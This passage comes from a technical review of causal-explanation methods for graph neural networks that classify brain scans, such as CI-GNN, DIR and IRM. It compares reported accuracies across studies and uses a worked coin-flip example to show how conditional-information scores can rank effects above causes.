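EH-BrainGNN is also informative because it drops the split, so it has no block β and no conditional mutual information. It looks for a subgraph that predicts the diagnosis while sharing as little information as possible with the full graph, an approach called the information bottleneck. BrainIB, an earlier model from the same group, does the same. Both have to estimate mutual information, and EH-BrainGNN uses the same kind of similarity tables as CI-GNN to do it. The models also differ in other ways, including the readout, so the results don't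 isolate the effect of the split, but they do show that a model can find a predictive subgraph at least as well without it.

Zheng, Lu and colleagues then trained each model on the Chinese data and tested it at four sites in Japan. CI-GNN's accuracy was 0.58, 0.61, 0.65 and 0.69. At the site where it reached 0.69, the probability that it ranked a random member of one class above a random member of the other was only 0.58, and guessing would give 0.50. Much of the accuracy there probably came from one class being larger. EH-BrainGNN scored between 0.66 and 0.74.

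In a leave-one-site-out test within China, EH-BrainGNN averaged 0.73 and the support vector machine averaged 0.65. The original table also lists 0.73 for CI-GNN on this test, but EH-BrainGNN beat CI-GNN by seven points in the ten-fold comparison. The original leave-one-site-out figure for depression therefore looks too high, and the 0.77 in the text even more so.

### Where accuracy stands now

CI-GNN is easiest to compare with other methods on ABIDE because many researchers use that dataset. Their figures vary widely. *Defining and Benchmarking a Data-Centric Design Space for Brain Graph Construction* (2025) reports 60% to 64% for three standard graph networks. *Brain-HGCN* (2025) reports 87.3% on 871 people for a network that uses curved instead of flat geometry, and lists a competing method at 86.4%.

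*Beyond Anatomy* (Madani, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a gap can arise. In one analysis, five graph networks voting together reached 95.0% accuracy on ABIDE. The test set contained 60 people from hospitals that also appeared in the training data, and test results may have influenced which version of the model the researchers kept. An intermediate model was reported to be 84.0% accurate, which is impossible on 60 people, since 50 correct answers give 83.3% and 51 give 85.0%. In a separate analysis of 1,035 people, a graph network did worse than all three simpler methods. The two analyses differed in too many ways to attribute the drop to a single cause, but they show that a high score on a few dozen people establishes little.

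The table compares CI-GNN's results with those of three other studies that state how they divided the data. One is *Brain Network Classification Based on Graph Contrastive Learning and Graph Transformer* (2025). Another, *Beyond Site Agreement* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested 17 methods, including its own method, BRIO, at unseen sites.

| Source | Method | Test | Accuracy on ABIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
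| *CI-GNN* | CI-GNN | Random split | 71% |
| *Brain Network Classification Based on Graph Contrastive Learning and Graph Transformer* | Graph transformer | Five-fold | 70.9% |
| Madani and colleagues | Support vector machine | Five-fold | 69.4% |
| Madani and colleagues | Graph network | Five-fold | 58.3% |
| *CI-GNN* | CI-GNN | Unseen sites | 71% |
| Wang and colleagues | BRIO | Unseen sites | 62.2% |
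| Wang and colleagues | Standard graph network (GCN) | Unseen sites | 56.1% |

CI-GNN's 71% is in line with other good results on mixed sites, including the support vector machine's, but it is nine points above the best result at unseen sites in a September 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues. Given how CI-GNN did in the depression rerun, the gap is more likely due to an easier original test than to a better method. CI-GNN could still be better than the methods they tested, since they did not include it and may have selected and processed the scans differently. On depression, the best method they tested reached 64.4% at unseen sites, also well below CI-GNN's original figure. They also used SRPBS, but not to diagnose schizophrenia, so their 78.8% there is not comparable with CI-GNN's 93%.

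One of the methods they did include, DisC, has a similar aim to CI-GNN. It tries to separate the causal part of each graph from a part that reflects bias in the data. With the main division of the brain into regions, DisC scored below the standard graph network on all four datasets, although the results varied so much between sites that most of these differences mean little. CORE, which corrects for differences between sites, came second to BRIO. Correcting for a known source of bias may be more useful here than training a model to find what is causal by itself.

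It is unsettled whether graph networks outperform simpler models in this field. *Rethinking Functional Brain Connectome Analysis* (2025) compares models on four brain-scan datasets, including ABIDE, and finds that simple models such as logistic regression do about as well as the most advanced graph networks. Chan, Girish and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering robust biomarkers of psychiatric disorders from resting-state functional MRI*, reviewed 65 studies that used graph networks and found an average accuracy of 75.7% among those with more than 100 scans. They concluded that basic graph networks don't clearly beat simpler methods, but that more carefully designed ones do. Their evidence for the more careful designs comes largely from the studies that introduced them, many of which did not control for model size.

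### Agreement with earlier clinical findings

Nobody knows which brain connections cause depression, so researchers can't check an explanation of a brain scan against a known answer, as they can with a planted motif. They usually look for earlier studies that implicate the same regions. For depression, CI-GNN highlighted connections around the left rectus gyrus, at the base of the frontal lobe, and relatively few in the cerebellum. Mesinovic and colleagues repeat these findings in their review as an example of separating causally relevant connections from spurious correlations.

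Such agreement is weak evidence of causation, because the earlier studies mostly compared patients with healthy people too. Suppose patients move more in the scanner, or take a drug that healthy volunteers do not, and this changes a connection. Both the old studies and the new model would find that connection, even though the change has nothing to do with the cause of the illness. A connection that changes as a result of depression would produce the same agreement. The studies may also share data, since Chan and colleagues found that, for each disorder, most of the work they reviewed relied on the same source.

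Agreement with earlier studies is also easy to find. A common map divides the brain into 116 regions. If earlier studies have linked 60 of them to depression, a connection chosen at random has a 77% chance of involving at least one of the 60. A researcher who reports the matches and leaves out the rest can make almost any list of connections look plausible.

Support in the literature is strong evidence that a connection is causal only if earlier studies support causal connections much more often than others. Suppose one in ten of the connections a model highlights is causal, and earlier studies support 80% of the causal ones and 70% of the others. Finding support for a connection then raises the probability that it is causal only from 10% to about 11%.

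The literature is too inconsistent to be a firm standard for comparison. Chan and colleagues found that the highlighted features varied greatly between studies of the same disorder, with only a small subset of regions recurring. They called the usual comparison with earlier work "subjective and inconsistent". Some studies in their review found that the highlighted features changed with the dataset, the model, or the explanation method applied to the same model.

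A plausible explanation doesn't show that a model is accurate, either. Madani and colleagues found that a graph network relied heavily on the posterior cingulate cortex and the precuneus, two regions that fit existing hypotheses about autism. But this was their simplest graph network, and its accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 95.0% for their ensemble. They say the regions describe what the classifier used, and note that such a pattern cannot rule out an influence from head movement, age, sex or hospital.

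One diagnosis may also cover several patterns of brain connections. Zheng, Lu and colleagues grouped patients with depression by the representations that EH-BrainGNN learned and found three subtypes, each with its own set of connections. One involved the cerebellum, where CI-GNN had found little. *BPI-GNN* (2024), another follow-up to CI-GNN, also divides patients into subtypes and reports higher accuracy than 11 other methods on three psychiatric datasets. If these subtypes are real, a single list of connections for depression could average over them and describe few patients well.

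Researchers could at least check whether an explanation is stable before looking for support in the literature. A brain network is an estimate from a few minutes of noisy recording. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of this noise by cutting each recording into blocks, drawing blocks at random to make new recordings of the same person, and recalculating the network from each. Models whose representations agreed better across hospitals did not always give more stable predictions for the same person. The same procedure could show which connections remain in CI-GNN's explanations when the scan changes slightly. Only those would need a causal explanation, and they could still reflect medication or movement.

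## Does the part labelled causal cause the outcome in the world?

To answer this question, we need an example whose causes we know. Nobody knows which connections in the brain scans cause the illness, so we use an artificial example instead. It has three yes-or-no inputs, C, S and N, and a label Y. C is a fair coin toss. Y copies C but flips it 25% of the time, and S copies Y but flips it 10% of the time. N is a separate coin toss. So C causes Y, Y causes S, and N is noise. In medical terms, C might be a risk factor, Y a disease and S a symptom.

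In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) used these flip rates in one of the two training sets of Colored MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits coloured red or green. There, C is whether the digit is 5 or higher, Y is the label, and S is the colour.

### The effect outscores the cause

A copy of a fair coin toss carries 1 bit of information about it, minus the entropy of the flips. C and S differ when exactly one of the two flips happens, which is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30% of the time. The three pairs therefore share the following information:

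I(C;Y) = 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits

I(S;Y) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits

I(C;S) = 1 − 0.881 = 0.119 bits.

S depends on C only through Y, so everything C and S share is also information about Y. Conditioning on one of them subtracts that overlap from the other:

I(C;Y|S) = 0.189 − 0.119 = 0.070 bits

I(S;Y|C) = 0.531 − 0.119 = 0.412 bits.

The static Granger test scores the true cause about a sixth as high as the effect. It correctly gives N a score of 0. These values are exact, so more data or a better estimator would not change them.

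Suppose a model splits the three inputs into a causal block α and a non-causal block β. CI-GNN's two causal terms favour splits with a high I(α;Y|β) − I(α;β), which is the information α gives about Y once β is known, minus the information α and β share. By the chain rule, C and S together carry 0.531 + 0.070 = 0.601 bits about Y. The table gives the results in bits, calculated from unrounded values.

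| Contents of α | Contents of β | Conditional term | Overlap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and S | N | 0.601 | 0 | 0.601 |
| S | C and N | 0.412 | 0.119 | 0.294 |
| N | C and S | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | S and N | 0.070 | 0.119 | −0.049 |

The correct split ranks last, below one whose causal block contains only noise. Changing the weight of the overlap penalty would not help, because α = {S} and α = {C} have the same overlap, so S would stay 0.342 bits ahead. Using the plain term I(α;Y) would not help either, because it is 0.531 bits for S and 0.189 for C. A trained CI-GNN might end up with a different split, because it learns its blocks instead of sorting ready-made inputs and must also rebuild the graph, but its causal terms would not push it towards the correct one.

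The overlap penalty also discourages separating a cause from a spurious feature that isn't an effect of Y, as with the motifs and base graphs of SPMotif. Suppose S copies C instead of Y, again with 10% flips. The static test now gives the right answer, 0.070 bits for C and 0 for S. But the split score is still highest with both in α, at 0.189 bits, compared with 0.070 − 0.531 = −0.461 bits for the correct split.

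### The Markov blanket

Yu and colleagues explain the general rule behind the first result through the Markov blanket of Y, the smallest set of inputs that makes all the others useless for predicting Y. The blanket contains the direct causes of Y, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. In their example, the blanket of lung cancer contains smoking and genetics (causes), coughing and fatigue (effects), and allergy (another cause of coughing).

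An input has a positive removal score exactly when it belongs to the blanket, under two standard assumptions. The first is that the data include every common cause of the recorded variables. The second, called faithfulness, is that every independence in the data reflects the causal structure rather than a coincidence. Faithfulness rules out cases such as two exact copies of one input.

An input can get a positive score without causing the outcome. Allergy gets a positive score because a patient who coughs is more likely to have cancer if they have no allergy. Curing the allergy would not change anyone's risk of cancer.

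This selection is ideal for prediction. Asking about the cough and the allergy helps a doctor diagnose cancer, but treating either would not prevent it. Yu and colleagues use the name "causal feature selection" for methods that search for the blanket, so a method with that name can select features that are not causes of the outcome.

Studies that compare patients with healthy volunteers scan people after the illness has begun. The Markov blanket of a diagnosis can therefore contain a connection that made the illness more likely, a connection that the illness or its treatment changed, and a measure of head movement. Movement belongs in the blanket if it distorts a connection that the illness also changes, because knowing how much someone moved helps to interpret that connection. The static test should give all three a positive score.

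However, its ranking could be badly misleading. If a drug leaves a mark that matches the diagnosis 90% of the time, and a connection that raises the risk matches it 75% of the time, these are the same rates as for S and C. A model could then predict depression well from an α that consists mostly of consequences of depression. Leaving out medicated patients would remove the effects of the drug but not those of the illness.

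### How strong is a cause?

Even for a true cause, the size of the score can be wrong. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) proposes five requirements for a measure of the strength of a causal arrow, and two of them determine the correct strength in the example. The first is that if X → Y is the entire causal graph, the strength of the arrow is the mutual information I(X;Y). The second is that the strength depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and how those causes are distributed, so other effects of Y don't matter.

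Under these requirements, the arrow from C to Y has a strength of 0.189 bits. The static test gives 0.070 bits, which is 63% too low. There is no arrow from S to Y, so the 0.412 bits for S do not measure causal influence.

The score for C also depends on things unrelated to C's influence. In the other Colored MNIST training set, the colour flips 20% of the time instead of 10%. C affects Y exactly as before, but its score rises from 0.070 to 0.123 bits because S is now a worse substitute for it. In the medical version, a risk factor would seem more important if doctors recorded a symptom less carefully.

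Leaving out the effects does not fully solve this problem. Suppose a timer sets a switch and fails 1% of the time, and the switch controls a lamp that is on half the time. The switch is the lamp's only direct cause, with a strength of 1 bit. But the timer's setting nearly always predicts whether the lamp is on, so the switch scores only 0.08 bits given the timer. As the timer's failure rate approaches zero, so does this score, even though the switch's causal strength stays at 1 bit.

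Janzing and colleagues define the strength of the causal arrow from X to Y by the effect of cutting it. They replace the value of X that reaches Y with a random one, drawn from the usual distribution of X but independent of everything else, and use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the distribution of Y changes. In their example, older people request a vaccine more often, and it works less well for them. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection corresponds to giving out the same number of vaccinations at random.

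They proved that this strength equals the conditional mutual information given the other direct causes, plus a correction that is never negative. The correction is zero if the causes are independent, so a removal score based only on direct causes is correct in that case but can be too low when the causes are correlated.

The criticism also applies to information flow, which O'Shaughnessy's method and OrphicX maximise. In the exclusive-or example, the flow from either input alone is zero even though Y depends on both. Conditioning on the other input fixes this, but Janzing and colleagues show that this approach fails when one input is a near-copy of the other.

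They present their requirements as natural but do not insist that every sensible measure must meet them. Their calculation also takes the causal graph as given and requires knowing how Y responds to combinations of causes that may never occur in the data. A researcher can use it to correct the size of a known cause's influence, but not to determine that C is a cause and S is not.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

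A defender of these methods can reply that they explain a model, and a model's inputs do cause its output. The example supports this. When C and S disagree, S matches Y 75% of the time, so the classifier with the fewest errors ignores C and always predicts the value of S. Changing S by hand would change every prediction. An explanation that identifies S as the cause of the predictions is therefore correct about the classifier, even though S has no influence on Y.

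Schwab and Karlen take this position when they warn that CXPlain's scores do not reveal causes in the real world. The same defence works for Gem, OrphicX and O'Shaughnessy's method because they also explain trained networks.

It does not work for methods that make claims about the label. CI-GNN assumes that α causes the diagnosis and trains α on the diagnosis itself. *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) has a more ambitious aim. Its method, DIR, looks for the part of a graph that determines the true label, and the paper offers a theorem in support. Such a claim needs information beyond C, S and Y, which can come from the order of events, data collected under different conditions, or experiments.

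### Inputs that come before the label

The simplest remedy is to remove S because it happened after Y. Quinzan, Soleymani and colleagues (2023), in *DRCFS*, worked out when this is enough. Their score for an input Xⱼ is

χⱼ = average of (E[Y | all inputs] − E[Y | all inputs except Xⱼ])²,

where E[Y | …] is the best prediction of Y under squared error. This equals the ideal removal score under squared error.

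They proved that χⱼ is above zero exactly for the direct causes of Y if three conditions hold:

- Y is a function of its direct causes plus noise.
- The noise is independent of all the inputs.
- Y does not affect any of the inputs.

The inputs may affect one another in cycles, and hidden variables may influence several of them. But a hidden variable that influences both an input and Y would generally break the second condition, because its effect on Y would be part of the noise.

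Quinzan and colleagues give a counterexample for each of the last two conditions. One compares two systems. In the first, X has variance 1 and Y is X plus independent noise of variance 1. In the second, Y has variance 2 and X is half of Y plus independent noise of variance 0.5. X causes Y in the first system and Y causes X in the second. But if everything is Gaussian, no statistic could distinguish them, because both have the same joint distribution, in which X has variance 1, Y has variance 2 and their covariance is 1. The other counterexample shows the same problem when the noise in Y correlates with X.

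In the running example, with Y coded as 0 or 1, the score is 0.010 for C and 0.107 for S. After a researcher drops S, C scores 0.0625 and N scores 0, which is the right answer. The calculation illustrates the remedy, although a flipped bit is not quite the additive noise that the theorem requires. The researcher has to know that S came later, either from the dates of the measurements or from knowledge of the subject.

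The causal order is sometimes obvious. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss images labelled by people, who look at the picture before choosing a label, so the pixels come before the label. An X-ray labelled with a biopsy result is different, because the tumour affects both the image and the result. Most of the brain datasets are more like the X-ray than the images labelled by people.

The method's name is short for doubly robust causal feature selection. It estimates the best prediction and a second function that corrects errors in that prediction. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the two estimates, so if each is off by a tenth on a suitable scale, the product is only a hundredth. This reduces the effect of the regression errors that cause many conditional independence tests to fail.

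Quinzan and colleagues tested the method on four standard networks with known causes and report that it missed none of the direct causes. However, it also selected inputs that were not direct causes. On ALARM, a network of 37 variables, an accuracy of 0.833 means six mistakes among the 36 candidate inputs, all of which must be false positives because the method missed no causes. No variable in ALARM has more than four direct causes, so the method selected at most ten inputs, six of which were wrong. On three of the four networks, a program that selected nothing would have made no more mistakes, though it would also have found no causes.

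*Double Machine Learning Based Structure Identification from Temporal Data* (Angelis, Quinzan and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to time series. Y may influence later values of the inputs, because the test uses only values from before Y. The paper therefore replaces the static version's third condition with the assumption that the inputs and Y do not affect each other within a single time step. The noise in Y must still be independent of the past, which rules out the earlier example of a hidden series W that drives X first and Y later.

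They describe their test as the first Granger test that assumes no particular form of dependence and whose error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves the error. They report that it is faster and more accurate than existing methods.

### Data from several environments

A researcher who doesn't know the order of events may still have data from several environments, such as different hospitals, countries or years. Arjovsky and colleagues' method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for a representation of the input for which the same predictor is best in every environment.

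The two training sets of Colored MNIST show why this could work. The colour matches the label 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other, while the digit matches it 75% of the time in both. Only the best prediction from colour therefore changes between the sets. The best prediction from pure noise would also stay the same, because noise is equally useless in every set, so IRM also minimises prediction error.

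The practical version of IRM minimises

loss + λ × (slope)²,

summed over the environments. The slope is how fast an environment's loss would change if all the model's predictions grew by the same factor, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Code each variable as −1 or +1 and use squared error. The best prediction from colour is 0.8·S in one environment and 0.6·S in the other. Ordinary training on colour alone would settle on 0.7·S, where the slopes are −0.14 and +0.14, so IRM penalises it. The best prediction from the digit is 0.5·C in both, where both slopes are zero.

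In the test set, Arjovsky and colleagues reversed the colours so that colour matched the label only 10% of the time. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Training sets | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training without colour | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |

IRM evidently learned to rely mainly on the digit without an explicit instruction to ignore colour. Conditional mutual information could not have revealed the problem with colour here, because a colour that is wrong 90% of the time carries as much information as one that is right 90% of the time. S therefore scores 0.412 bits in the test set too.

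Arjovsky and colleagues also connect invariance with causation. They define an intervention as replacing one or more of the equations that generate the data, and call it valid if it leaves the average response of Y to its causes unchanged and keeps the noise in Y within bounds. A predictor is then invariant across all valid interventions if and only if it uses only the direct causes of Y.

Real training data contain only a few environments, and the weak point is inferring from them what holds in all environments. For a linear representation that reduces d inputs to r numbers, a theorem by Arjovsky et al. requires more than d − r + d/r environments that differ in a sufficiently general way. With 100 inputs and 10 numbers, that is more than 100 environments. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models, although two environments were enough for Colored MNIST.

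The environments must also differ in how the non-causal features relate to the label. If the colour matched the label 90% of the time in both training sets, nothing in the data would lead IRM to reject it. Hospitals could serve as environments for brain scans, but if a drug changed the brain in the same way at every hospital, IRM would not filter out those changes. Dividing one dataset at random doesn't help, because both halves have the same distribution.

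IRM has done less well in other tests. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that the practical version failed on variations of Colored MNIST, most clearly when colour, rather than the digit, had the stable relationship with the label. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), each label had two colours, and IRM never did better than ordinary training with either of two definitions of the environments. If no colour appeared with more than one label, colour would have predicted the label equally well in every environment, which would explain the failure. A model trained on greyscale images worked perfectly, but removing colour in this way requires already knowing that it is irrelevant.

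### Environments made by recombining graphs

Wu and colleagues designed DIR to get the benefits of several environments from a single dataset. Its first network scores the edges of each graph and keeps the top share, such as 40%, as the causal part. DIR stores the rest of each graph in a bank and pairs each causal part with leftovers from other graphs, so a house that came with a tree might now appear with a ladder. Training minimises the average loss over these pairings plus a penalty on how much the loss varies between them. A second classifier, which uses only the leftovers, adjusts the predictions during training, but the final prediction uses only the causal part.

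Wu and colleagues call these swaps interventions, but they intervene on the non-causal part only if the split is already correct. Suppose DIR had to choose between C and S in the running example, and the prediction depended only on the chosen input. If it chose S, the swaps would shuffle C, and S would still match the label 90% of the time whatever value of C it was paired with. The loss would be 0.47 bits for every pairing. If it chose C, the loss would be 0.81 bits for every pairing, so DIR would choose S, the effect.

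Wu and colleagues exclude this case by assumption. In their causal graph, the non-causal part may share a cause with the causal part or be an effect of it, but it adds no information about the label once we know the causal part. In the running example, it adds 0.412 bits. The assumption is reasonable for an artificial graph whose label records the motif, but much less so for a scan taken after diagnosis.

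Their main test, Spurious-Motif, meets the assumption because the motif alone determines the label, as in SPMotif. Each of its 18,000 graphs joins one of three motifs to one of three kinds of base. In the most biased training set, 90% of the graphs with each motif have the same kind of base. In the test set, the pairing is random and some of the bases are larger.

| | Balanced training set | Most biased training set |
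|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary training | 43.0% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy, IRM | 42.3% | 35.1% |
| Accuracy, DIR | 47.0% | 39.9% |
| Top five edges in the motif, best rival | 21.5% | 14.8% |
| Top five edges in the motif, DIR | 25.7% | 19.2% |

DIR did best in every comparison, but its accuracy under heavy bias was only about six percentage points above the 33.3% expected from guessing. More importantly, about four of the five edges it ranked as most causal lay outside the motif. An explanation of the network can be correct even if it covers only part of a motif, but DIR is meant to identify what determines the label, which is known here to be the motif.

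DIR also did slightly better than its rivals on real data. On molecules screened for activity against HIV, for example, its ranking score was 77.1%, compared with 76.2% for ordinary training. Nobody checked the selected atoms against known causes of the activity, so such results show that a method still works when the data change, but not that the atoms it selects cause the activity.

*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) examines the general problem with artificial environments. It gives impossibility results for existing methods of this kind and minimal assumptions under which a method can learn an invariant part of a graph. A new method based on those assumptions did better on 12 datasets. DisC's results on brain scans in Wang and colleagues' 2026 comparison were less encouraging.

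### Experiments

A researcher can test directly whether an input causes the outcome by intervening on it. Suppose a researcher sets C at random for 200 people, 100 with each value. About 75 people in one group and 25 in the other will have Y = 1. If the researcher sets S at random instead, about 50 people in each group will have Y = 1. Random assignment breaks any link between the input and hidden confounders, so the researcher doesn't have to assume a form for the noise or list everything that might influence Y.

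The design of the experiment still matters. Janzing and colleagues reject the average effect as a measure of causal strength because it is zero in the exclusive-or example. Quinzan and colleagues define a direct cause as an input that can change the distribution of Y while the experimenter holds all other inputs fixed. An experiment that varies several inputs together can detect such a cause.

The researcher must also measure the outcome again after the change. When DIR joins a house to a new base, it keeps the old label on the assumption that the base doesn't affect the label. A chemist can test this kind of assumption by making the molecule with and without the highlighted group of atoms and checking whether each version causes mutations.

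Brain networks are much harder to test, because changing one connection is likely to change others. The learned block α is also difficult to test because CI-GNN calculates its numbers from the scan, and no experimenter can set them directly in a patient. The subgraph is easier to test because it consists of particular connections, although an experimenter would still need a way to change them.
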